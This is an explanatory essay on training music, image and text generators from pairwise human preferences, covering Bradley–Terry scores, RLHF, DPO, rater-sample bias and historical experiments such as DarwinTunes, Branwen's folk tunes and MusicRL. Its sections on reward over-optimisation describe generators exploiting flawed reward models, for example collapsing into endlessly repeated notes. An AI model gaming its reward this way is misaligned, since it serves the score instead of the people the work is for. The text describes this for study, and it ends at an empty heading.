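# Training music, image and text generators on human preferences: whose taste they learn and what a preference vote measures

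## How a generative model is trained on choices between two works

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, music or video, usually in response to a written request such as "slow piano for a rainy evening". Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of existing works, so its outputs resemble whatever was common in the collection. This stage doesn't measure whether anybody likes the outputs. In *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, Herremans and Roy (2025) make this criticism about music in particular, where a piece can closely match the statistics of existing recordings and still not move a listener.

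Many developers therefore add a second stage, training on human preferences. They show people two outputs made for the same request, record which one each person picks, and adjust the generator to make more outputs like the ones people pick. Each record is called a pairwise preference. A rater is anyone whose choices are recorded, such as a paid worker, a professional musician, or a member of the public who clicked a button on a website.

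In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that turns choices into scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces its central equation back further, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Chatbot developers made the method standard, and it has since spread to other media. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same method for diffusion models, which many image systems use to generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The developers of MusicRL, a music generator, collected about 300,000 pairwise preferences.

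### Why developers ask for choices and not marks

People use rating scales differently, and asking them to choose between two works avoids this problem. Speech and audio researchers have long asked listeners to rate each clip on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). Suppose a generous listener would give clip A a 5 and clip B a 4, while a strict listener would give them 3 and 2. If the strict listener hears only A and the generous one hears only B, B wins by 4 to 3, although both listeners would choose A if they heard both clips.

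In *TuneJury*, a paper on an automatic judge of generated music, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say they use comparisons because rating scales vary from person to person and from one session to the next. They expect this variation to be especially strong in music, where so much depends on individual taste. A comparison lets each rater judge both works on their own scale. The paper also cites earlier work on image quality, in which comparisons gave less variable measurements than direct ratings.

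Asking people to choose between two works is also practical because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, people recognise a good output far more easily than they can write down what would make one good. But a vote doesn't record how strongly the voter felt. The same vote for A could come from someone who found it slightly nicer than B, someone who couldn't bear B, or someone who disliked both and had to pick one.

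### From votes to scores

A generator can make more works than people could ever compare, so developers usually use a reward model to predict raters' preferences for outputs they haven't judged. A reward model is a second neural network that takes a request and an output and returns a single number, the score. For text, developers often build it from a copy of the generator, with a new final layer that outputs the score. Kim and colleagues put a small network on top of existing audio and text analysers.

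The Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the votes. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its predicted win rates match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If 60 raters in 100 pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405, because σ(0.405) = 0.6.

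The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to other scores. The model also assumes that all outputs for a request can be placed on a single scale. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B beats C by the same margin, the model predicts that A beats C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent of the time. But a group of people can prefer jazz to folk, folk to techno and techno to jazz, and no set of single scores can reproduce that cycle.

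### From scores to a changed generator

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The generator makes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Write π for the generator, meaning the probability it gives to each possible output y for a request, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the version before this stage. The objective is

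$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the generator's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The divergence is the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old probability, averaged over the outputs that the new version makes. It is zero if nothing has changed. The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts against the average score.

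*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, so the generator should stay close to them. The penalty is also meant to keep outputs varied, so that the generator doesn't produce only a few high-scoring answers. How well it keeps them varied depends on β, as the example below shows.

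The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each output's original probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Nobody can do the rescaling directly for a real generator, because it requires a sum over every possible song or picture. Developers instead make repeated small updates that move the generator toward the distribution the formula defines.

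Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is more stable and needs less computation. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the score in terms of the generator, so that $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ plus a term that is the same for every output of a given request. That term contains the sum that is impractical to compute, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. This gives a formula for the chance that a rater picks A over B, with the generator's own probabilities in place of the scores, and the developer can fit the generator directly to the preference pairs. Each update makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes where the generator currently has the order most wrong.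 DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and still uses β.

### A 60 per cent majority

Suppose a music generator, asked for a love song, makes only two kinds of result, style A and style B, each half the time. Raters compare them and 60 per cent pick A. The score gap is then ln 1.5. Since the two styles start out equally likely, the solution gives odds of A to B of

$$e^{(\ln 1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

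At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, and the trained generator makes A 60 per cent of the time, the same share as in the votes. At β = 0.5 the odds are 1.5² = 2.25, and it makes A 69 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and it makes A 98 per cent of the time. The votes are the same in all three cases. DPO gives the same figures because it has the same optimum.

The penalty does little at β = 0.1 because it is small compared with the gain in score. Going from half A to all A raises the average score by half of 0.405, or about 0.20. The KL divergence of that move is ln 2, about 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69β. This is more than three times the gain at β = 1 but only 0.07 at β = 0.1, where the optimum is to make almost only A.

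Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved the general two-output version of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers of language models typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if 80 per cent of raters prefer one output and β = 0.1, the trained model produces the majority's choice 99.9999 per cent of the time. At β = 0.01, even a 51 per cent majority would see its choice produced 98 per cent of the time. With no penalty (β = 0), the model always produces the majority's choice, however small the majority, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show with a 51 to 49 split in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

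These figures are for the optimum, and real training runs often stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues grant that stopping early reduces the distortion, but it cannot remove it, because the optimum itself is distorted. Comparing values of β between systems can also mislead, because only the ratio r/β enters the solution. Doubling all the scores therefore has the same effect as halving β.

Raising β strengthens the penalty, which preserves the old generator's variety but also its habits. Suppose the generator makes A only 20 per cent of the time before this training. At β = 1, training raises A's share to just 27 per cent, although 60 per cent of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues show that the trained generator matches the raters' split when β is 1 and the starting version is equally likely to make either work, but real starting versions lean heavily towards some outputs. When they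 drew two random answers from each of two language models and compared the probabilities the model gave them, one answer very often had nearly all of the combined probability, possibly because longer texts are less probable. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one part for staying close to the old version and another for variety, so that a developer can set them separately.

Whether the jump from 60 to 98 per cent is a fault depends on what produced the other 40 per cent of votes. If every rater slightly prefers A but picks B four times in ten through haste or inattention, a generator that nearly always makes A gives everyone what they want. If six raters in ten always pick A and four always pick B, the same generator fails four listeners in ten. The pooled votes look the same in both cases, and so does the gap estimated by the Bradley–Terry fit. Slocum and colleagues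 partly accept the first reading. Raters disagree on 37 per cent of pairs in the collection of chatbot comparisons they used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error, which some extra weight for the majority helps filter out. This is often a fair assumption for factual answers, but it is much harder to defend for a choice between two love songs. Distinguishing the cases requires a record of who cast each vote, ideally with some pairs put to the same person twice.

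### The same generator, different raters

Now suppose the crowd consists of two groups. People in group 1 pick style A 90 per cent of the time, and people in group 2 pick it 20 per cent of the time. The eventual audience is split evenly between the two groups, so if everyone in it voted, A would get 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55 per cent of the votes.

However, the developer asks whoever is available rather than the audience. Suppose four in five raters come from group 1. Then A gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 per cent of the votes. At β = 0.5, the trained generator makes A about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if the raters had the same mix of groups as the audience.

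| Raters (group 1 / group 2) | Votes for A | A's share of output, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 76% | 76% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 50 / 50 (as in the audience) | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 20 / 80 | 34% | 34% | 21% | 0.1% |

The population gap is the difference between the people who rate and the people who use the system or judge the result. In the first row, it adds 21 percentage points to A's vote, and optimisation at β = 0.5 increases those 21 points to 31. In the last row, the generator and the two groups' tastes are the same, but the panel is recruited mostly from group 2. At β = 0.1, style A almost disappears, even though the audience slightly prefers it.

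Every reward model in that table is exactly right about its own raters. No larger number of votes from the same panel would help.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better work

Real reward models are imperfect, which causes a separate problem called reward over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising, but the outputs stop improving or get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it. Collecting enough human judgements to track the effect would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for the human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and watched what happened to the gold score. At first both scores went up together. Then the gold score levelled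 off and fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting version, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where a and b depend on such things as the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The same rise and fall appeared without any training of the generator, when they simply drew many outputs and kept the one with the highest score.

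Ordinary selection explains part of this. If a score is true quality plus some random error, the highest-scoring of a thousand outputs is chosen partly for its quality and partly for a lucky error. Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about the error, this effect would only slow the improvement. They saw a decline, so there must also be another cause, such as the reward model being systematically wrong about certain kinds of output.

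Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) builds on this by using the number of comparisons collected to set how far the model may move from its starting version. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping the training earlier, with no measurable gain in the gold score for a given distance from the starting version, although they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. DPO and related methods have the same problem of overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same shape fits their results, with win rates judged by the language model GPT-4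 in place of the gold score.

All of that evidence concerns text and uses a machine in place of the human judge. In a small test on music, Kim and colleagues used their reward model to steer two generators by adjusting the random noise from which each clip starts. For one generator, SAO-small, the average reward score rose from 0.16 to 0.40 over 30 requests. But the clips moved further from a reference collection of real music (from 1.07 to 1.57 on a distance measure), and an automatic measure of how well the clips matched the written requests fell slightly. For the other generator, TangoFlux, which started from a much lower reward score, all three measures improved. No new listeners judged these clips, so the SAO-small result is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the music got worse.

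### Four questions for each case

About 83 per cent of the pairs in TuneJury's training data come from crowdworkers, and the rest come from visitors to a public voting site and professional musicians. Halpern and colleagues say a reward model must generalize from the sampled raters to the wider population, as well as to new requests and new outputs. The two-group example shows how much can depend on generalizing to the wider population.

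"Which do you prefer?" and "Which fits the request better?" can have different answers, so the meaning of a vote depends on which question raters were asked. In one of TuneJury's sources, raters heard the clips without seeing the request, so their votes don't measure how well the clips matched it. In another, musicians rated songs on five aesthetic scales instead of comparing them, and Kim and colleagues later made pairs from the ratings.

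Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by how often each would beat a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that tends to favour a work most people find acceptable over one that some love and others hate. Many developers also reduce several votes on a pair to the majority's verdict before fitting the model. If five raters are drawn at random for each love-song pair from the crowd in which 60 per cent prefer A, and only the majority verdict is kept, A wins 68 per cent of the pairs. At β = 0.5, that raises A's share of the output from 69 per cent to 82 per cent.

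To tell what optimisation did, readers need to know the strength of the penalty or how far the generator moved, and they need a judgement of the results from outside the training loop. The reward model's own score is unsuitable because training is designed to raise it. Fresh human judges can provide the judgement, and it matters whether they come from the same pool as the raters or from the audience.

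## Three earlier experiments: a song written from a poll, loops evolved by ratings, and a model trained on one person's choices

People made art from recorded preferences well before developers had reward models. In the 1990s the painters Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid commissioned opinion polls about art and painted the results, and the composer Dave Soldier then did the same with songs. In 2012 a group at Imperial College London published an experiment in which website visitors' ratings decided which short pieces of music were kept and combined to make new ones. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, tried RLHF on folk tunes in the winter of 2019–20, with himself as the only rater.

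### Paintings and songs made from polls

In 1994 Komar and Melamid, who had emigrated from the Soviet Union to New York, hired the polling firm Marttila & Kiley to ask Americans what they liked in a painting. According to Ross's 1995 *Artforum* essay *Poll Stars*, the multiple-choice questions covered colours, sizes, subjects, brushstrokes, and sharp angles or curves, as well as people's politics and shopping. One question, quoted in Salon's *Survey says …*, asked whether people preferred paintings that were busy and full of objects or as simple as possible. The artists then painted one canvas from the popular answers and another from the unpopular ones.

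*America's Most Wanted* is a mostly blue landscape about the size of a dishwasher, with water, some deer and George Washington. The Russian version is also a blue lakeside scene, but with Jesus instead of Washington. The unwanted paintings for both countries are garish abstractions with triangles and a lot of red. The project later spread to more than a dozen countries and to the web, where 3,001 people filled in the questionnaire, according to the *Director's Introduction to The Most Wanted Paintings on the Web* from Dia, the New York arts centre that hosted the project online.

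Soldier wrote a similar questionnaire about music, and about 500 visitors to Dia's website answered it in spring 1996. He and the lyricist Nina Mankin used the results to write two songs. His notes for Komar, Melamid and Soldier's *The People's Choice Music*, dated June 1997, list what they took from the answers:

| | Most Wanted Song | Most Unwanted Song |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 5 minutes | over 25 minutes |
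| Players | three to ten | a large group |
| Instruments | guitar, piano, saxophone, bass, drums, violin, cello, synthesizer | accordion, bagpipe, banjo, flute, tuba, harp, organ, synthesizer |
| Voices | low male and female voices, in rock and R&B style | an operatic soprano who raps, and a children's choir |
| Words | a love story | cowboys, holidays, advertising jingles, political slogans |
| Tempo and volume | moderate tempo, moderate to loud | abrupt jumps between extremes |

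Soldier and Mankin still had to do most of the composing, because the poll couldn't supply a melody, a chord sequence or a line of verse. In the unwanted song, the soprano's cowboy lyrics mention the philosopher Wittgenstein and the children shout "Yom Kippur!", but no respondent had specifically asked to include or exclude either.

Soldier predicted that 72 ± 12 per cent of listeners would "unavoidably and uncontrollably" like the wanted song, and that fewer than 200 people in the world would enjoy the unwanted one. The tone is deadpan, and the project was partly a satire on polling. Komar and Melamid told the *Daily News* that art made from polls was wrong, and added, "We are as wrong as Clinton is." But Soldier stated his assumptions, so readers can check what the predictions depend on.

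For the unwanted song he assumed no covariance between dislikes, meaning that somebody who hates bagpipes is no more likely than anybody else to hate elevator music. The share of people who can tolerate every feature is then the product of the shares who can tolerate each one. If half of all listeners could tolerate each of 25 features, only one in 2²⁵ could tolerate them all, or about 175 people worldwide in 1997. But people who enjoy one kind of strange music often enjoy others, so the song's true audience is probably much larger.

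For the wanted song, Soldier assumed that preferences for each feature follow a bell curve and that a song combining the favourites would be similarly popular. His notes report no listening test to support the 72 per cent figure. Majority support for each feature also doesn't guarantee majority support for the combination. Salon reports that 57 per cent of respondents chose a medium tempo. If five features each had 57 per cent support, and the choices were independent, only 6 per cent of people (0.57⁵) would have picked all five. More than 6 per cent might still like the song, because people can enjoy a song at their second-favourite tempo. But the respondents answered questions about separate features, and nobody can work out from their answers how they would respond to a finished song.

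The synthesizer and "intellectual stimulation" as a subject for lyrics appear on both lists, presumably because some respondents loved them and others couldn't stand them. Soldier counted likes and dislikes separately, so the split is still visible in his results. An average score would have put the synthesizer somewhere in the middle, next to instruments that nobody has strong feelings about.

Salon's reviewer found the wanted song boring in the manner of Celine Dion, and had to play it at least 12 times to hear all of it because their mind kept wandering. The reviewer preferred the unwanted song, calling it a "hilarious mess". This is one critic's opinion, and critics hear far more music than most people do, so it is weak evidence against a claim about 72 per cent of listeners.

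The reviewer's worry about the sample is more serious. Professional pollsters ran the painting survey, but the music survey drew its respondents from visitors to the website of a gallery known for an installation that fills a room with dirt. The project's later description omits this population gap: the album page for Mulatta Records' *The People's Choice* (2001) calls the respondents "over five hundred Americans", which suggests a national sample.

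### Shared taste or familiar pictures

The wanted paintings from different countries looked so alike that they started an argument about where taste comes from. Ross reported in 1995 that Komar and Melamid were beginning to believe experts who suspected a genetic component. Ross was wary of the idea and connected it with a wider revival of biological explanations. The philosopher Denis Dutton later argued in *The Art Instinct* (2009) that humans evolved to like open landscapes with water, trees and animals because such places had suited their ancestors. Arthur Danto, a philosopher and art critic, had argued that people who are asked about paintings think of the pictures they know best, which in much of the world are the landscapes on calendars. Dutton replied that calendar makers print landscapes because people already like them.

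The polls can't settle whether the taste is inborn or learned from calendars, since either would produce the same answers. Ross noticed that most paintings for sale on the street in Moscow were still landscapes, which fits both views, because Russians saw a lot of landscapes and presumably also bought them. The similarity of the finished canvases is weaker evidence than the similarity of the poll answers, because the same two artists painted all of them and had to decide how to turn percentages into a picture. A better test would compare people who grew up seeing very different images.

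Votes on generated music or images have the same weakness. When a rater picks one of two songs, the vote doesn't record whether they chose it because it sounded familiar or because they would have loved it even if they had never heard anything like it.

### DarwinTunes: music bred by ratings

Soldier's respondents answered questions about music in general, whereas people in DarwinTunes, the Imperial College experiment, rated sounds they had just heard. Robert MacCallum ran it with the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and others to find out how much listeners' choices could shape music without a composer.

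A piece of computer code determined how each eight-second loop of music sounded. MacCallum avoided the sounds of real instruments because listeners have prejudices about them. In Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), he gave the example that some people hate accordions. Some of Soldier's respondents had already expressed the same dislike.

New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* and Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) describe how the selection worked. The program began with two random ancestors and mixed their descendants for 100 generations without any human choice, to build up variety. It then kept a population of 100 loops. Visitors to the website heard loops in random order and rated each one on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", without seeing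 anyone else's ratings. Each time 20 loops had been rated, the program kept the ten with the best ratings as parents and deleted the other ten. It paired the parents, and each of the five pairs produced four new loops that mixed the parents' code and added some random mutations. To complete the generation, the 20 new loops replaced all 20 rated ones, including the parents.

*Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports 2,513 generations and 6,931 raters. New Atlas gives totals of 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops, or about 12 ratings per person and 1.7 per loop. One or two people's ratings therefore usually decided whether an eight-second loop survived. Some listeners will also have rated more strictly than others, but as long as they all heard loops at random, this made selection slower and noisier without pushing the music in any particular direction.

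The original ratings can't be compared across months, because the audience and its expectations may have changed. To find out whether the loops had improved, the researchers drew 2,000 at random from the whole history of the experiment and had listeners rate them again. The listeners didn't know which generation a loop came from. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off.

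The researchers also used music-analysis software to measure the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythms. Both rose along with appeal and levelled off at about the same time. In control populations, where loops bred without any ratings, both measures were already much lower by generation 100, so mixing and mutation alone would not have produced the same chords and rhythms.

### Why the loops stopped improving

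To test whether the plateau came from listeners having got what they wanted, the researchers estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity would appeal most. The loops hadn't reached it, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

They then turned to the Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary biology that splits any change in a population into two parts. Write z for a trait such as chord clarity, w for the number of offspring a loop leaves, and Δz for the difference between a loop and its offspring in that trait. A bar means an average over the population. Then

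$$\Delta\bar z \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term, selection, is positive if loops with clearer chords leave more offspring. The second, transmission, is negative if offspring tend to have muddier chords than their parents.

Suppose 20 rated loops have an average clarity of 50, and the ten that listeners keep have an average of 54. Selection then contributes +4. If the offspring of those ten average 53, transmission contributes −1, and the new loops are on average 3 points clearer than the old ones. Now suppose that, a thousand generations later, listeners are just as choosy and selection still contributes +4, but the offspring are on average 4 points less clear than their parents. The total change is zero, so the music has stopped improving even though listeners still choose the better loops.

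MacCallum and colleagues attributed the plateau mostly to this second kind of change, a fall in the fidelity of transmission. MacCallum told New Atlas that the program took bits from each parent at random. This did little harm when the loops were simple, but once a loop had a melody and a bassline that worked together, its offspring might get the melody without the bassline, or two basslines and no melody. The BEACON Center, summarising a commentary by the biologist Chris Adami, similarly reported that clear chords and complex rhythms tended to occur together in the appealing loops, and that breeding was probably splitting them up. The researchers also considered that pleasing music may be fragile, so random mutations are more likely to spoil it. They later changed the website to mix like with like.

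The program was therefore limited by how it made new loops. More or better raters would have made selection more accurate, but the offspring would still have come out worse than their parents. Any generator that learns from choices has the same kind of limit, since people can only choose among the things it can make.

### What kind of improvement it was

MacCallum told Inside Science that the music had become more pleasing "to western people", but that "more pleasing is not the same as a Mahler symphony." The qualification about western people comes partly from the experiment's design. He had built every loop from four bars of four beats on the conventional Western twelve-tone scale so that it wouldn't sound alien to the participants.

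The participants also had their own taste. The loops came to sound like electronic dance music, and Leroi told Scientific American that he wouldn't be surprised if many of the raters were young ravers. He had played the loops at parties and found them danceable, though not something to listen to all night. The rise in appeal is good evidence about the people who visited the site, but it is unknown whether other audiences would have heard the same improvement.

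Sharon Levy, who taught music literature at the Juilliard School, objected that the loops were only eight seconds long. She told Inside Science that much of what people value most in Western music lies in how a composer arranges and transforms material over a much longer time. New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism* objects more broadly that the experiment demonstrates evolution only in an environment whose rules the researchers had set. The review *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* discusses a related criticism, that musicians change music deliberately rather than waiting for random mutations. I think these objections weaken the case for DarwinTunes as a model of music history, but they don't refute its narrower finding that thousands of quick ratings turned noise into something listeners liked more, up to a point.

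### One rater and 7,429 pairs

DarwinTunes had no reward model, because people rated the loops directly. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern Branwen describes an attempt to run the full RLHF procedure at home on two graphics cards. His generator was a small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He had already trained it to write folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents melodies with letters, so a text model can write them. He trained a reward model on his own choices between pairs of tunes, used it to train the generator, and rated the new tunes. He repeated this cycle about 23 times in three months.

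OpenAI had written the code for English prose, and the first obstacle was a rule that gave a score of −1 to any output without a full stop near the beginning. ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the generator had nothing to learn from until Branwen removed the rule.

For each comparison he played about ten seconds of each tune, slightly sped up, and picked one. He reasoned that a tune with a bad start was unlikely to turn out well, and that many rough ratings would be worth more than a few careful ones. He got through about 200 pairs in an hour before he needed a break. He had hoped to do other things while rating, but if he read anything, he forgot the first tune before the second had finished. After more than 40 hours he had 7,429 pairs. That count is slightly too high because he entered each tie as two opposite votes.

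A script added many more votes by giving an automatic loss to any tune that wouldn't play or that contained a pattern from a list of known failures. This brought the total to 25,508 votes, about 71 per cent of them from the script. Branwen later suspected that this had trained the reward model to detect broken notation, when he wanted it to learn which tunes sounded good.

Many of the training runs collapsed. The generator would find a pattern that the reward model scored highly, usually a note or two repeated endlessly, and then produce almost nothing else. This is an extreme form of reward over-optimisation. One tune, "CreamPot", repeats the note C bar after bar. When Branwen rated the bad pattern down and retrained, the next run would collapse into a slightly more complicated one a day or so later. He pointed out that a single tune with the maximum score satisfies the training objective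 as well as a thousand different ones.

The KL penalty is supposed to discourage this kind of collapse. Branwen had weakened it, cutting the starting β from 0.15 to 0.02, because he thought it was stopping the generator from exploring. When he restored the stronger penalty, the generator stayed stable for a long time and then suddenly collapsed.

He stopped the final run early, before he expected it to collapse, and tested it against the generator he had started with. He compared 210 pairs of tunes, listening to each tune for up to 20 seconds without knowing which version had written it. The trained version won 93 of the comparisons, or 44 per cent (his write-up gives 46). If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would happen about one time in ten, so the test doesn't establish that training made the tunes worse, but it leaves very little room for an improvement.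 By contrast, he heard an immediate difference when he removed the spaces from the tunes in the original training data.

### Why it failed, and why poetry was harder

Branwen mainly suspected that he had too few ratings. OpenAI's researchers had needed up to 60,000 for some text tasks. He also thought his pairs were uninformative. OpenAI's raters had compared different continuations of the same opening, so their votes could reflect only the part that differed. Branwen compared two unrelated tunes, which might differ in key, rhythm, melody and everything else, and his vote didn't show which difference had mattered. He likened the OpenAI design to studying identical twins, which lets researchers detect an effect with far fewer people.

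Each tune also appeared in only one comparison. Branwen worried that the reward model might have memorised which tune won each pair without learning any general scale of quality. He proposed collecting overlapping comparisons, calculating Bradley–Terry scores from them, and training the reward model to predict those scores.

Branwen had begun with poetry but gave it up after a few rounds. The poems took too long to rate, and most imitated modern free verse, so he had to judge them mainly on their meaning. Their faults also varied. One otherwise plausible poem about a farm mentions a "house of cheese". A vote against it could be about the cheese, the rhythm or the ending, and a small reward model would need to have learned a good deal about houses to identify which. The typical fault in the music was repetition, which is easy to hear and should be easy for a model to detect. Branwen had the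 impression that training did reduce it. Music went better than poetry in that limited sense, although the final tunes were no better overall.

### What the raters had in front of them

| | People's Choice songs | DarwinTunes | Branwen's tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | about 500 visitors to an art centre's website | 6,931 visitors to the experiment's website | one person |
| What they judged | descriptions of musical features | eight-second loops, one at a time | about ten seconds of each of two tunes |
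| How the answers were used | popular features went into one song, unpopular ones into another | the top ten of every 20 loops bred | a reward model learned to predict the choices |
| Test of the result | none in the composer's notes | blind ratings of 2,000 loops | 210 blind comparisons by the same person |

Branwen's experiment had no population gap, because the person who rated the tunes was also the audience and the final judge. He still didn't prefer the result. Getting the right people to vote doesn't help if the reward model can't learn from their votes. DarwinTunes had a much larger and more varied group of raters, who each listened for under two minutes on average, and it produced a measurable improvement. This may be partly because people kept rating the actual loops, so there was no reward model whose errors the program could exploit. The process took about 190 hours of human listening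 to produce loops that last eight seconds.

Soldier's respondents judged written descriptions, and raters in the other two projects heard only eight or ten seconds of music at a time. The Salon reviewer complained that the Most Wanted Song couldn't hold a listener's attention for five minutes, which nobody could judge from a ten-second clip.

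## MusicRL: a music generator trained on 300,000 user choices

Gwern Branwen suspected that his 7,429 comparisons were too few to train a good reward model. Researchers at Google DeepMind had about 40 times as many for MusicRL, because theirs came from members of the public trying out Google's music generator, MusicLM. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as the first music generator fine-tuned on human feedback. Branwen had tried this with folk tunes about four years earlier, but his generator wrote notation, and its final version was no better than the one he started with. MusicRL produces finished sound, and listeners in tests clearly preferred it to the original MusicLM.

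### A trophy for the better clip

Google announced MusicLM in January 2023 and let the public try it from 10 May in AI Test Kitchen, its site for experimental systems. A user typed a description such as "soulful jazz for a dinner party", or chose a suggested one, and received two 20-second clips. They could then give a trophy to one of the two.

Cideron and colleagues deliberately gave users no instructions about what to judge, because they wanted to capture overall taste without steering people towards particular musical qualities. But the launch announcement, Yim and Manickavasagam's *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM* (2023), invited users to give the trophy to the track they liked better, to help improve the model. Anyone who read it would have taken the trophy to be about liking, since it didn't mention how well the clip matched the description.

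Herremans and Roy write that users judged overall quality, musical coherence and text adherence, which contradicts Google's account of the collection. They may have confused the users with the raters who later evaluated the finished systems and did receive criteria of this kind. The difference affects what the votes mean. If Google had asked users to consider the description and they had chosen clips regardless of how well they matched it, they either couldn't hear the mismatch or didn't care about it. Without that request, they may not have thought about the description.

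The team counted a choice only if the user had listened to both clips, though they don't specify for how long. After filtering, they had 300,000 pairs. These include no ties because the trophy was optional, and someone with no preference could leave without voting. The published figures don't include how often this happened, so the 300,000 choices could come from nearly all the pairs people played or from a small fraction of them.

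### Predicting who gets the trophy

MusicLM represents sound as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of codes. Some tokens carry the broad structure of the music and others carry the detail of the sound. The generator predicts the tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts words, and a decoder turns them into audio.

To make the reward model, the team took a trained copy of MusicLM and trained it further, using the Bradley–Terry model, to return a single score for a prompt and a clip. They needed to start from a trained model because, in early attempts, a reward model trained from scratch predicted the choices no better than chance. Each choice provides very little information, only which of two clips the user preferred, and a network that has never processed music has a lot to learn before it can use that.

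The team trained the reward model on 285,000 pairs and tested it on the other 15,000. It picked the clip users preferred 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margin of error is under one percentage point, so the model had certainly learned something. Reinforcement learning can use even this small advantage, because training scores many thousands of clips and errors in different directions tend to cancel out. But the generator also learns any consistent bias in the scores.

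The team also used two automatic scores that don't depend on users. The first comes from MuLan, a model trained on music clips and loosely related descriptions, and measures how closely a clip matches its prompt. The second estimates sound quality, such as whether a clip resembles a professional recording or contains distortion. Cideron and colleagues trained the sound-quality model on 5,000 clips, each scored from 1 to 5 by three raters who were told to judge only the sound, not the quality of the music.

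### Three versions of the generator

MusicRL comes in three versions. MusicRL-R is MusicLM trained on the text-match and sound-quality scores. MusicRL-U is MusicLM trained on the reward model built from user choices. MusicRL-RU is MusicRL-R after a further, shorter round of training on the user reward model.

During training, a second network predicts the score the generator would usually get. Training makes a clip's tokens more likely if the clip scores above this prediction and less likely if it scores below it. This stage uses only prompts, not recordings.

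Users had judged 20-second clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one being trained, which made 30-second clips. The team scored the first and last 20 seconds of each training clip separately and averaged the two scores, so the reward was never based on the clip as a whole.

Most of the prompts didn't come from users either. The team had LaMDA, a Google language model, describe 150,000 popular songs, and split its answers into about 4 million sentences to use as prompts. The 300,000 user prompts made up about 7 per cent of the total. Each of these differences makes the reward model more likely to err. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between generators and propose collecting new user choices on music from the version being trained, as Branwen did on a small scale.

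### What the selected raters preferred

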